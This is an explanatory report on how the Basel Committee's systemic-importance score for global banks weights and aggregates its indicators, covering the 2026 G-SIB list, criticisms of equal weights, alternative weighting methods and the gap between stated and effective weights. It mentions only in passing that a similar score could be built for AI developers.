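# Weighting and aggregation in systemic-importance scores, from global banks to AI developers

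## How a bank's systemic-importance score is calculated

A systemic-importance score represents the damage a firm's failure would do to everyone else. Bank supervisors calculate one every year for the world's largest banks, and a bank with a high enough score has to hold extra capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before any creditor loses. The number is a composite score, meaning that it combines measurements of several things, such as a bank's lending abroad and its stock of derivatives, into one figure. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common rules for international banks, wrote the method. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created in 2009 in response to the financial crisis, publishes the resulting list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. The FSB named the first group in November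 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

### What the score measures

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the rulebook chapter that contains the method, starts from the problem that a bank choosing its size and risks considers its own gains but not the damage its collapse would do to other banks, their customers and the wider economy. The problem gets worse if creditors believe that the state will not let the bank fail, because they then have less reason to monitor it or charge it for taking risks. The bank then takes more risks, which makes distress more likely. The largest banks also operate in many countries, so no national authority can deal with the problem alone.

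The Committee defines systemic importance as the impact a bank's failure would have, regardless of how likely the failure is. Lenders make the same distinction between the loss they would suffer on a default and the probability of the default. A small, reckless bank can be weeks from collapse and still score close to zero, while a large, cautious bank scores high. Although the score measures the harm a failure would cause, the extra capital makes failure less likely, since a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. Separate rules on winding up failed banks aim to reduce the harm.

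The score measures systemic importance indirectly. It adds up a bank's shares of various activities, on the assumption that a bigger share goes with greater damage if the bank fails, and does not estimate what the failure would cost in euros. The Committee preferred this method to statistical models of systemic risk because it covers many dimensions, is relatively simple and, in the Committee's judgement, is more robust than the models available.

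### The five categories and their indicators

The Basel method calculates a bank's score from thirteen indicators, each a single measured quantity, grouped into five categories. Supervisors average the indicators within each category, then combine the categories. The rule assigns a percentage weight to each indicator and each category. Every category gets 20 percent, for reasons given in the next section.

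| Category | Indicator | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (20%) | Total exposures | 20% | The balance sheet plus commitments and derivatives outside it |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity (20%) | Cross-jurisdictional claims | 10% | Claims on borrowers abroad |
| | Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | 10% | Debts to creditors abroad |
| Interconnectedness (20%) | Intra-financial system assets | 6.67% | Claims on other financial institutions |
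| | Intra-financial system liabilities | 6.67% | Debts to other financial institutions |
| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | The bank's own bonds and shares in investors' hands |
| Substitutability (20%) | Assets under custody | 6.67% | Securities the bank safeguards for clients |
| | Payments activity | 6.67% | Payments the bank makes over the year |
| | Underwritten transactions in debt and equity | 3.33% | New bonds and shares the bank brings to market |
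| | Trading volume | 3.33% | Turnover in securities already on the market |
| Complexity (20%) | Notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives | 6.67% | Face value of derivatives agreed outside exchanges |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | Assets the bank values by model, for want of market prices |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | Securities the bank may sell before they mature |

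Each category reflects a different way that a bank's failure can spread damage. When a very large bank fails, other banks cannot quickly take over its business, and confidence in them falls. Activity abroad makes it harder for authorities to coordinate the winding-up. Interconnectedness spreads damage most directly, because banks owe each other money and one that cannot pay causes losses at others. Despite the category's name, a high substitutability score means that a bank is hard to replace. If a bank keeps custody of a fifth of the world's securities, for example, its clients have few other places to go. Complexity makes winding up a bank slower and more expensive.

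Trading volume is the newest of the thirteen indicators. The Committee added it in a revision published in July 2018 and made room for it by cutting the weight of underwriting from 6.67 to 3.33 percent. Underwriting covers the sale of new securities by issuers, and the Committee also wanted to cover the later trading of those securities among investors. The revision also extended six indicators, including total exposures, to the insurance subsidiaries of banking groups.

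### From euros to a single number

The raw amounts cannot simply go into a sum. A large bank may have derivatives with a face value of €30 trillion and underwriting of €5 billion, and in a plain total the underwriting would vanish. Normalisation solves this by converting indicators to a common scale before anyone combines them. The Basel version uses shares:

indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample)

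The factor of 10,000 expresses the share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks by total exposures, the previous year's G-SIBs (unless supervisors find a compelling reason to drop one), and any bank that national supervisors add. Supervisors first convert all amounts into euros, mostly at the 31 December exchange rate.

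An earlier version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, which took effect in December 2019, uses a hypothetical bank to show how very different quantities are converted to points. The bank has total exposures of €2,000 billion out of €80,000 billion, which gives 250 points. It safeguards €20,000 billion of clients' securities out of €100,000 billion, which gives 2,000 points. Its underwriting is €5 billion out of €5,000 billion, which gives 10 points.

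The score is relative because it is based on each bank's shares of the sample's totals. If every bank in the sample doubled all its business, no score would change, although any one bank's failure might then do far more harm. A bank's score can also rise because its rivals shrink while it stays the same size, or because its home currency rises against the others.

Next comes the category score, which is the average of the indicator scores within the category. For interconnectedness the example bank has 300, 125 and 200 points, an average of 208.3. The Committee's text speaks of a simple average throughout, but since the 2018 revision that description no longer fits substitutability, where the weights in the table imply

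substitutability = (custody + payments) ÷ 3 + (underwriting + trading volume) ÷ 6.

The score for the substitutability category is also capped at 500. The Committee introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that the category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody. JPMorgan and Citigroup have avoided higher requirements because of the cap, according to the Risk.net analysis *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*.

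In the last step, aggregation, the Committee takes the simple average of the five category scores and rounds it to the nearest whole point. This is linear aggregation, which multiplies each normalised value by its weight and adds the results, since averaging five categories gives each a weight of 20 percent. If a bank's share of the sample's total exposures rises by one percentage point, its final score rises by 20 points. The same increase in its share of custody business adds 6.67 points, as long as the bank is below the cap, and in its share of trading volume, 3.33 points.

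Suppose a hypothetical bank scores 400 for size, 300 for cross-jurisdictional activity, 400 for interconnectedness, 900 for substitutability and 500 for complexity. These scores add up to 2,500, for an average of 500. The cap reduces the substitutability score to 500, which lowers the total to 2,100 and the final score to 420. The 80-point difference affects the bank's capital requirement only if a threshold separates the two final scores.

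### The cut-off, the buckets and the surcharge

A bank whose score reaches the cut-off of 130 is a G-SIB. Above that point, the Committee divides scores into buckets 100 points wide, each with its own surcharge. The surcharge is extra capital of the highest quality, set as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (the bank's assets, with risky ones counted for more than safe ones under supervisors' rules). The cap lowers the invented bank's score from 500 to 420, which moves it from bucket 4 to bucket 3 and reduces its surcharge from 2.5 to 2 percent. With risk-weighted assets of €1 trillion, the bank would need €5 billion less capital. In the Committee's own example, the cap also moves the hypothetical bank down a bucket, from 350 points and a surcharge of 2 percent to 283 points and 1.5 percent.

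The Committee's text gives no derivation for the cut-off of 130 points. The shares of all banks in the sample add up to 10,000 points, so the average bank in a sample of exactly 75 would score 133 before the cap. The cut-off is therefore close to the average for the world's largest banks, which is perhaps a lower threshold than the phrase "systemically important" suggests. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2025), the web page where it publishes the data for the exercise, describes the thresholds as fixed at end-2012.

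OKdiario's *Santander gana peso en la banca mundial* (2026) reports that the Spanish bank Santander scored 208 on data for the end of 2025, with 493 points for cross-jurisdictional activity, 178 for size and 166 for complexity. The score is the average of five categories, so their points add up to about 1,040, which leaves only about 200 for interconnectedness and substitutability together. Nearly half of the total therefore comes from cross-jurisdictional activity. The other four categories average about 137, just above the cut-off.

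### Supervisory judgement

Supervisors can override the score by adding a bank that scores below 130 to the list, or by placing a bank in a bucket that does not match its score. The Committee wants this to be rare and requires documented evidence about the impact of a failure. It does not accept arguments that a bank is unlikely to fail, or that its home country has good rules for winding it up.

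A home supervisor that proposes a lower capital requirement for its own bank must give a stronger justification than one that proposes a higher requirement. The reverse applies to authorities from other countries, which must give a stronger justification when they propose a higher requirement for a foreign bank. These rules guard against supervisors favouring their own banks or burdening those banks' foreign competitors. The Committee then makes recommendations, and the FSB and national authorities make the final decisions in consultation with it.

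### The 2026 list

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026, with the same 29 banks as the November 2025 list. The buckets and surcharges below come from Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian report on the release. The score ranges are calculated from the cut-off and the width of the buckets.

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks |
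|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Goldman Sachs, Groupe Crédit Agricole, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, Deutsche Bank, Groupe BPCE, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

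The top bucket is intentionally empty. To discourage banks from growing into it, its surcharge is one percentage point higher than bucket 4's, while every other step between buckets is half a point.

Two banks changed buckets in 2026. BNP Paribas rose from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and the Japanese group MUFG fell from bucket 2 to bucket 1. Changes in complexity had the strongest effect on the scores, Portfolio reports, and the FSB gave much the same explanation for the three moves of 2025. The new capital requirements apply from 1 January 2028, although a bank that has moved down can normally use the lower figure at once. The Federal Reserve sets the surcharge for American banks, according to Gandel's *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026), and uses a variant of the method. Besides holding more capital, G-SIBs must hold additional debt that can absorb losses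 in a failure, plan for their own winding-up and meet stricter expectations for risk management, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Publishes 2025 G-SIB List* (2025).

Anyone can check a bank's score, because the Committee publishes the sample totals and each bank's thirteen indicators. It does this partly so that banks can see how their own decisions would change their scores. The same data presumably help a bank work out how much it would have to shrink, and on which day, to lower its score. Some banks do make themselves look smaller around the reporting date, a practice known as window-dressing. The Committee consulted on proposals to curb it (summarised in Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). On 16 October 2026 it published final amendments against the practice and opened a consultation on a review of the whole method (Basel Committee, 2026).

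Regulators could build the same kind of score for the developers of artificial intelligence.

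## Where the equal weights come from and what could replace them

Anyone who builds a score for AI developers must decide how much each measurement counts. The obvious precedent is the Basel Committee's score for global banks, which gives each of its five categories a weight of 20 percent. The Committee has explained why it chose those categories, but where it sets their weights, it gives no reason for making them equal.

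### The Committee's reasons

The weights first appeared in July 2011, when the Basel Committee published its method for consultation. The Committee took size, interconnectedness and substitutability from a 2009 report to the G20 by the International Monetary Fund, the FSB and the Bank for International Settlements. It added cross-jurisdictional activity because the surcharge was to apply internationally, and complexity because a complicated bank is harder to wind up. It then set the weight of each of the five categories at 20 percent in a single sentence, and weighted the indicators within each category equally in the next.

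The Basel Committee did defend its decision to use indicators. It cited their breadth and simplicity, and argued that statistical models of a bank's contribution to systemic risk were at a very early stage and might miss some of the ways a bank matters. In its November 2011 reply to comments, it called the indicators approximate measures and claimed that together they gave a "robust ranking" in line with "experience and sound judgement". It also promised to test changes to the indicators to make sure they did not produce implausible results. Presumably, supervisors had a rough idea of which banks belonged near the top and wanted a formula that produced a similar ranking.

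That attitude suggests an argument for equal weights that the Committee never spelled out. If the indicators are crude proxies, nobody can be precise enough to justify choosing between 18 and 23 percent. The Basel Committee's July 2013 rules repeat the equal weights and still do not defend them. The rules also introduce the cap on substitutability, so the Committee evidently had a view on how much influence a category should have, but it published no account of that view apart from the weights.

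### The charge that the weights are arbitrary

Within weeks, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a lobby group for the largest banks and other financial firms, objected in its *Comment on Consultative Document on “Global systemically important banks”* (2011) that the Committee had justified its choice of categories but not the equal weights of the categories or of the indicators within them. It argued that the score reflected the Committee's judgements and was not derived empirically. GFMA's members would be subject to the surcharge, and most of the letter attacks the surcharge itself, but its criticism of the weights was accurate. In its reply of November 2011, the Committee addressed objections to particular indicators, supervisory judgement and the size of the surcharge, but not the question about weights.

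Critics with the opposite aim have reached a similar view. In *Are Basel's Capital Surcharges for Global Systemically Important Banks Too Small?*, Passmore and von Hafften (2017), two Federal Reserve economists, argue that the surcharges should be much higher. They treat the score as right on average but fallible, and estimate that the cut-off would have to fall from 130 points to 52 to be 95 percent confident of catching every bank that belongs on the list. According to Busch, Cappelletti and colleagues (2021), in *How useful is market information for the identification of G-SIBs?*, the longer study behind that note found it hard to identify strong arguments for the weights other than simplicity. Busch and colleagues, writing in a European Central Bank series, largely agree. They find the weights easy to apply and explain, but say they have "little empirical underpinning" and depend on expert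 judgement.

Officials also considered unequal weights workable. The parallel score for global insurers gave 45 percent to non-traditional insurance and non-insurance activities, 40 percent to interconnectedness, and 5 percent each to size, global activity and substitutability, according to the consultancy Risk Control Limited (2015). Those weights reflect a definite opinion about how an insurer's failure would hurt others. That opinion may have been wrong, but it is easier to dispute than equal weights of 20 percent.

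### Equal for categories, unequal for indicators

The Basel weights are equal across categories but not across indicators. Total exposures has a weight of 20 percent because it is the only indicator in its category, while custody has 6.67 percent and trading volume 3.33 percent. If the Committee had weighted all thirteen indicators equally, each would count for about 7.7 percent and the categories would have very different weights.

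| Category | Indicators | Weight if categories are equal | Weight if indicators are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 20% | 7.7% |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 2 | 20% | 15.4% |
| Interconnectedness | 3 | 20% | 23.1% |
| Substitutability | 4 | 20% | 30.8% |
| Complexity | 3 | 20% | 23.1% |

Either column could fairly be called "equal weights", and the choice between them can cost a bank money. The invented bank in the previous section scored 400, 300, 400, 900 and 500 in the five categories, and 420 overall after the cap cut its substitutability score from 900 to 500. With the weights in the last column and the same cap, it would score 438 and move from bucket 3 to bucket 4, which would raise its surcharge from 2 to 2.5 percent.

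Whoever sorts indicators into categories is therefore also setting their weights, even if they discuss only the headings. If the Committee had made total exposures a fourth indicator under interconnectedness, the four remaining categories would each count for 25 percent. Total exposures would fall from 20 to 6.25 percent and custody would rise from 6.67 to 8.33 percent, although the categories would still have equal weights. The Committee has not always weighted indicators equally within categories either. When it added trading volume in 2018, it split underwriting's old share between the two and left custody and payments unchanged, rather than giving all four substitutability indicators 5 percent.

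### Double counting

Large banks tend to lend more to other banks, hold more derivatives and do more business abroad. GFMA concluded that the method over-weights size, because a bank's size raises its scores in the other categories as well as in the size category. The correlations support the premise that larger banks tend to score higher in the other categories. A correlation of 1 means two quantities move in perfect step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Using data for 2014 to 2018, and leaving out three Chinese banks as outliers, Busch and colleagues found that size had a correlation of 0.89 with interconnectedness, 0.75 with complexity, 0.66 with cross-jurisdictional activity and 0.57 with substitutability.

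If we assume for simplicity that scores in the five categories are equally spread out, a bank 100 points above average for size will typically be 89 points above average for interconnectedness, 75 for complexity, 66 for cross-jurisdictional activity and 57 for substitutability. The size category alone adds 20 points to the bank's final score, but that score will typically be about 77 points above average.

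The correlation between size and interconnectedness is not enough to establish whether adding them is double counting. It is if both measure the same danger. But if a big bank does one kind of damage because of its size and another because it owes money to other banks, both belong in the sum, however closely they are correlated.

The Committee's explanations suggest that some of the overlap is real. It included size partly because other banks cannot quickly replace a very large bank's activities, which is also what substitutability is meant to capture. It included cross-jurisdictional activity partly because international banks are harder to wind up, which is also why it included complexity. In both cases, the same harm enters the score under two headings. The Committee knew of the complaint about size by November 2011. One interconnectedness indicator was a ratio describing how a bank funds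 itself. Some members feared that replacing it with the amount of the bank's securities outstanding would make the problem worse, because a ratio, unlike an amount, does not automatically grow with the bank. The Committee replaced it anyway, partly because normalising a ratio differently from the other indicators caused confusion.

### Other ways to set weights

The standard catalogue of alternatives to equal weights is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD produced with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The Handbook covers scores that compare countries, for example on innovation or sustainable development, and demonstrates the methods on one such score, the Technology Achievement Index. The arithmetic is the same for banks, but a bank's score can affect how much capital it must hold.

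Equal weighting is itself one of the methods. It needs only a list of indicators and gives each the same share. As described above, it fails because the result depends on how finely someone has divided the list. A topic with four indicators can outweigh a topic with one.

Principal components analysis derives its weights from the data. The first component is the weighted sum of indicators that varies most across banks, with the squared weights constrained to add up to one. Indicators that rise and fall together reinforce each other in this sum, so they receive high weights. Suppose three indicators have the same spread, and the first two correlate at 0.9 while the third correlates with neither. The first component gives the first two equal weights and the third a weight of zero. Analysts often keep several components and weight each by the variation it explains. Keeping two here would raise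 the third indicator's weight from zero to about 34 percent, even with the same data.

Factor analysis assumes instead that a few hidden factors produce the indicators. The analyst estimates how strongly each indicator depends on each factor, called its loading, and derives the weights from the loadings. Busch and colleagues applied the method to the Basel indicators, after removing the part of each that size explains, as a first step towards weights fitted to share prices. Three factors stood out: capital-market business, activity abroad, and custody and payments. They then dropped the five of the eleven indicators that had no loading of at least 0.7, including all three indicators of interconnectedness. A cut-off of 0.6 would have kept three of the five.

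The interconnectedness result shows the main weakness of both methods, which is that their weights reflect how indicators move together among the banks in the sample, not how much harm each indicator represents. The Committee included the interconnectedness indicators because a failing bank passes losses directly to the institutions it owes. A table of correlations contains no information about such losses. It can show that an indicator adds little to the others in distinguishing banks, which is useful when deciding what data to collect, but that indicator may still measure the most dangerous thing a bank does. An indicator can also get a low weight because it is distinct from the others. If one bank handled most of the world's custody business and was ordinary in every other way, custody would correlate weakly with the other indicators, so a single-component analysis would give it a low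 weight.

Data envelopment analysis, which economists developed to compare the efficiency of organisations, abandons the idea of one set of weights for everyone. In the version called "benefit of the doubt", each country gets the weights that make it look best:

score of country c = the largest possible value of w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here the y's are the country's indicator values and the w's are its weights. No weight may be negative, and no country in the sample may score above 1 with the same weights. The analyst can also put other limits on the weights. The method produces a separate set of weights for each country. Applied to banks, it would choose the weights that make each bank look as systemically important as possible, which is the least favorable result for the bank. If one bank has 1,000 points for custody and 100 for size, and a second has the reverse, both score 1, while a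 third with 400 points in each scores 0.73. This approach has some merit, because dominance in a single market may be enough to make a bank's failure disastrous. But specialists tend to tie for the highest score, and a regulator would have to explain to two competitors why the same custody business counts heavily for one of them and hardly at all for the other.

The remaining methods rely on people's judgment. In a budget allocation, each member of an expert panel distributes 100 points among the indicators, and the averages become the weights. The method is quick, and the experts can consider harm directly. However, the results depend on who sits on the panel, and averaging can hide disagreement. If half the panel gives interconnectedness 40 points and the other half gives it none, the average is 20, the same as under the Basel rule. Experts may also give points to whatever worries them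 that year. With a dozen or more indicators, few people can keep all the trade-offs in mind.

The analytic hierarchy process makes the task easier by having experts compare only two items at a time. An expert states how many times more important one category is than another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9, and a calculation turns the answers into weights. If interconnectedness is three times as important as size, and size is twice as important as complexity, then interconnectedness should be six times as important as complexity. The weights are then 67, 22 and 11 percent. If the expert instead says that interconnectedness is only twice as important as complexity, the method reconciles the conflicting answers with weights of 55, 26 and 19 percent, and measures how inconsistent they were. This measure helps detect muddled thinking, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Five categories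 require ten comparisons, and thirteen indicators require 78.

In conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, respondents compare whole cases instead of stating weights, and the analyst works out which weights would explain their choices. For example, an analyst might ask supervisors which failure would be worse, that of a bank with 500 points for size and 100 for substitutability or that of a bank with 200 and 300, all else being equal. If they cannot choose, they judge 300 points of size to be as harmful as 200 points of substitutability, so size should have two thirds of substitutability's weight. This is a better question than "How important is size?", which invites a vaguer answer, because the weights in a score that adds categories together determine how many points in one category equal a point in another. However, the analyst needs many choices from many people, and those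 people have seen very few global banks fail.

The Handbook also covers opinion polls and a model that treats each indicator as a noisy reading of one hidden quality. Neither approach, nor any of the methods above, uses a record of the damage that failures have caused. With enough failures, one could estimate how damage depends on each indicator, but such failures are rare. Passmore and von Hafften had to use very poor returns on assets as a stand-in even to estimate how likely a failure is. Share prices could substitute for the missing record, but they have difficulties of their own.

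### The case for leaving the weights equal

Replacing equal weights could make scores harder to calculate and less stable. A bank can now recalculate its score with a pocket calculator once it has the sample totals. Scores also change little from year to year: Busch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a bank's score in one year and its score the year before. Weights from a principal components analysis would shift whenever the data did, and a bank might move up a bucket because the correlations in its competitors' data had changed. A regulator could freeze the estimated weights, but they would then be based on banks' data from a past year.

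Equal weights also give banks less to lobby over. Once a regulator agrees that 23 percent might be better than 20, each bank has a reason to commission a study showing that its own speciality deserves less weight. The protection is only partial, because banks can still lobby over the indicators and their definitions. GFMA wanted the Committee to reconsider underwriting, custody and the face value of derivatives, all of them large businesses for big banks. European respondents asked it to treat the European Union as a single market, which would have lowered their banks' cross-jurisdictional scores. The Committee put off the decision on the European Union. In 2011 it refused to drop underwriting, though it later halved that indicator's weight.

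The strongest argument for equal weights comes from psychology. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared formulas whose weights had been fitted to known outcomes with formulas that simply added up the predictors. For graduate students' grades, predictions using equal weights had a correlation of 0.60 with the actual results, compared with 0.57 for fitted weights tested on students not used in the fitting. For later faculty ratings, the correlations were 0.48 with equal weights and 0.38 with fitted weights. Fitted weights were clearly better on one task, telling neurotic patients from psychotic ones, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Both kinds of formula predicted better than the average human judge on all three tasks.

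Part of the explanation is that fitted weights reflect accidents of the sample that do not recur, as well as the real pattern. Equal weights avoid this error because they are not fitted to the sample. The other part is that when predictors correlate positively, most sensible weightings put people in nearly the same order. Basel's categories do correlate positively. Suppose the right weights were 35 percent each for substitutability and cross-jurisdictional activity and 10 percent for each of the others, far from Basel's 20 percent each. With the correlations reported by Busch and colleagues, and again assuming equal spreads, the two sets of scores would still correlate at 0.98. Busch and colleagues also found that their own weights produce scores comparable to Basel's, even though the weights differ a good deal.

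Dawes's result, however, holds only if each predictor points in a known direction, so that more of it means more of the outcome whatever the other predictors show. This is plausible for most of the Basel indicators. GFMA disputes it for custody, which it describes as low-risk and separable from the rest of a bank, and for underwriting, where it argues that competitors could step in. If GFMA is right about either, that indicator's correct weight is close to zero, and equal weighting cannot correct the mistake of including it. Dawes's argument shows that a score can tolerate poor weights when its indicators are well chosen, but it does little to justify a score whose indicators are not.

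Dawes could also check his formulas against students' grades and patients' diagnoses. Nobody has comparable data on the damage that the failure of each of the 29 banks on the list would cause. Dawes did recommend equal weights for cases without a measurable outcome, as long as people know which variables matter and in which direction, but that recommendation rests on analogy with the cases he could check. The correlations can still show that the choice of weights makes little difference to the order of the banks, but the Committee has only its experience and sound judgement to tell whether that order is right.

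Averages across a sample are also a poor guide to the effect on any one bank. If scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, two sets that correlate at 0.98 still differ by about 19 points for a typical bank, which is enough to move some banks across a bucket threshold. The differences are largest for specialists such as custody banks, whose profiles are the least typical. An admissions office can accept a few errors at the margin, but here such errors change how much capital a bank must hold.

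Dawes put his predictors on a common scale with equal spread before he added them. Basel's conversion into market shares does not equalize the spread, so a category in which banks differ widely affects the ranking more than one in which they differ little, even though each has a 20 percent weight.

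## How stated weights differ from actual influence

A category's weight determines how much each point in that category adds to a bank's final score. The category's effect on the differences between banks' final scores also depends on how widely their scores in that category vary. Suppose a regulator scores the only four banks in a market on two categories, size and custody business, each weighted 50 percent. The banks' shares of total size are 28, 26, 24 and 22 percent, and their shares of custody business are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. Their final scores are then 19, 23, 27 and 31. The banks rank in the order of their custody shares, the reverse of their order by size, because their custody shares vary much more than their size shares.

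The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly a bank's typical distance from the average. Any category score breaks down as

category score = average + z × standard deviation

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the bank lies above the average, or below it if z is negative. The Basel conversion into market shares gives all five categories the same average, because each set of shares adds up to the same total, but it does not give them the same standard deviation. Adding up the category scores therefore amounts to adding up the z values after multiplying each by its category's standard deviation, plus a constant that is the same for every bank. If banks are twice as spread out in custody as in size, the z for custody counts twice as much.

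### The study of 106 banks

Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2016), in *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring*, tested how much this matters for the Basel score. Outsiders could not have done so before 2014, when banks began to publish the data. They collected the twelve indicators then in use for the end of the 2014 financial year. Of the 114 banks in the supervisors' samples, 106 had disclosed everything. The other eight were Australian and Brazilian banks that had never been on the official list. When they applied the Committee's formula to these data, they reproduced the FSB's November 2015 list bucket by bucket, so there is little doubt that their data were right.

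Scores varied much more in some categories than in others. The standard deviation was 96 points for interconnectedness, 100 for size, 135 for cross-jurisdictional activity, 152 for complexity and 183 for substitutability before the cap. Custody accounts for much of the spread in substitutability. The median bank had 14 points for custody and the largest custodian had 1,746, more than a sixth of the sample's total. One bank scored 1,168 for substitutability as a whole, while no bank scored above 421 for size.

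Benoit and colleagues ran a simulation to isolate the effect of spread. They generated scores for 75 imaginary banks in five unrelated categories with the same average. The second category had twice the standard deviation of the first, the third had three times, and so on up to five. They averaged the categories with equal weights, compared the resulting ranking with the ranking in each category, and repeated this 1,000 times. The wider a category's spread, the more closely the final ranking followed it. When categories are unrelated, each one's share of the variation in the total is proportional to the square of its standard deviation. The fifth category therefore accounts for 25/55 of the variation, or 45 percent, and the first for 1/55, or less than 2 percent, although both have a weight of 20 percent.

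Their remedy is standardisation, which here means dividing each category by its standard deviation before averaging:

standardised score = (size ÷ σ₁ + interconnectedness ÷ σ₂ + … ) ÷ 5

Here σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the standard deviations of the categories across banks. Researchers in education and psychology have combined test scores in a similar way since the 1970s. In the simulation, the corrected ranking followed all five categories equally closely.

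With the real data, the standardised score identified the same 30 banks as the FSB but put some in different buckets. Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) each moved up a bucket and would have needed €5.2 billion and €8.4 billion more capital, respectively. HSBC and Morgan Stanley each moved down and would have needed €5.0 billion and €1.9 billion less. Total surcharges rose slightly, from €259 billion to €266 billion. With data from a year earlier, the standardised score added China Construction Bank to the FSB's list and removed Standard Chartered and State Street, one of the world's largest custodians.

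Benoit and colleagues' capital figures depend on an arbitrary choice of thresholds, although they present standardisation, unlike a cap, as free of arbitrary choices. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the units, so the official thresholds no longer apply, and they set new ones where they saw large gaps between scores. Morgan Stanley moved down because its score of 176 was below the new threshold of 183, but it would have stayed where it was if the threshold had been 176.

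### Calculating effective weight

The simulation shows the direction of the problem but leaves out the correlations among Basel's categories. A category's effective weight is its share of the variation in final scores, which reflects both its spread and its correlation with the other categories.

Let T be a bank's final score, and let c₁ to c₅ be the contributions of the five categories, each equal to the category score multiplied by its 20 percent weight. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, the square of its standard deviation. Since T is the sum of the five contributions, its variance splits into five parts:

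Var(T) = Cov(c₁, T) + Cov(c₂, T) + … + Cov(c₅, T)

Dividing both sides by Var(T) gives five shares that add up to 100 percent. These are the effective weights:

effective weight of category j = Cov(cⱼ, T) ÷ Var(T)

Benoit and colleagues publish the standard deviations and correlations that the formula needs, but not the effective weights. The percentages in the last two columns below were calculated for this report from those figures.

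| Category | Standard deviation, with cap | Stated weight | Effective weight, with cap | Effective weight, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 | 20% | 16.6% | 20.4% |
| Interconnectedness | 96 | 20% | 17.4% | 22.1% |
| Substitutability | 124 | 20% | 18.6% | 18.0% |
| Complexity | 152 | 20% | 26.1% | 20.5% |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 135 | 20% | 21.4% | 19.1% |

Complexity illustrates the calculation. The weights are all equal, so they cancel out and the plain category scores are enough. Complexity's covariance with the sum of the five categories is its own variance, 152² = 23,104, plus its covariance with each of the other four. Each of those covariances is the correlation between the two categories multiplied by their standard deviations, which for size gives 0.74 × 152 × 100 = 11,248. The five terms total 73,115. The variance of the sum is 279,942, so complexity's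 effective weight is 73,115 ÷ 279,942, or 26.1 percent. That variance implies a standard deviation of 106 for the final score, close to the 107 that Benoit and colleagues report.

With the cap in place, complexity has more influence than its stated weight suggests, and size and interconnectedness have less. The differences are at most about six percentage points. They are far smaller than in the simulation because the real spreads differ less and the categories are correlated. A bank that scores high on complexity tends to score high on size too, so both categories contribute to its high total.

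Without the cap, substitutability's standard deviation would be 183 instead of 124. If its correlations with the other categories stayed roughly the same, its effective weight would be about 26 percent and complexity's about 24 percent. The cap therefore lowers substitutability's effective weight to slightly below 20 percent and leaves complexity, which is uncapped, as the most influential category.

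After standardisation, all five categories have the same standard deviation, but their effective weights, shown in the last column, still range from 18 to 22 percent. Interconnectedness has the highest effective weight because it correlates most strongly with the other categories, at 0.81 on average, and substitutability has the lowest because its average correlation is only 0.61. (The column is approximate because Benoit and colleagues calculated those correlations with the cap on, whereas their standardised score has no cap.) Standardisation worked perfectly in the simulation only because the categories were unrelated. To give each category 20 percent of the variation here, a regulator would have to standardise and set stated weights of about 20, 18, 22, 19 and 21 percent, in the order of the table.

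These figures describe all 106 banks in the sample, most of which score far below the cut-off of 130. The spreads, correlations and effective weights may be different among the 30 or so banks whose capital depends on the score.

### A second measure of influence

Effective weight is not the only sensible definition of influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, proposed another for composite scores in general. They ask how much of the variation in the final score would disappear, on average, if one could hold a single variable fixed. The answer is a statistic called the correlation ratio:

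influence of category j = Var(E[T | xⱼ]) ÷ Var(T)

E[T | xⱼ] is the average final score among cases with a given value of xⱼ. If these averages lie on a straight line, the ratio equals the square of the correlation between the category and the final score. The ratio can also capture curved relationships, which a correlation understates.

On the straight-line assumption, the figures published by Benoit and colleagues give 92 percent for interconnectedness, 83 for complexity, 77 for size, 70 for cross-jurisdictional activity and 63 for substitutability. These percentages are again new calculations, with the cap applied, and they add up to more than 100 because the categories overlap. Interconnectedness comes first although it has the second-lowest effective weight. Its own points add little to the spread of banks' total scores, but a bank's interconnectedness is a good guide to its size and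 complexity, and so to its total. Standardising changes these figures by at most about three percentage points and leaves interconnectedness first and substitutability last.

Effective weight measures how much of the variation in the sum comes from each category, so it is the better guide for a regulator who wants to know whether one category dominates the rest. The correlation ratio measures how well a category predicts the total, and some of that predictive power comes from the category's correlation with other categories. If the Committee deleted interconnectedness, the ranking would probably change less than one would expect from the 92 percent figure, because size and complexity contain most of the same information.

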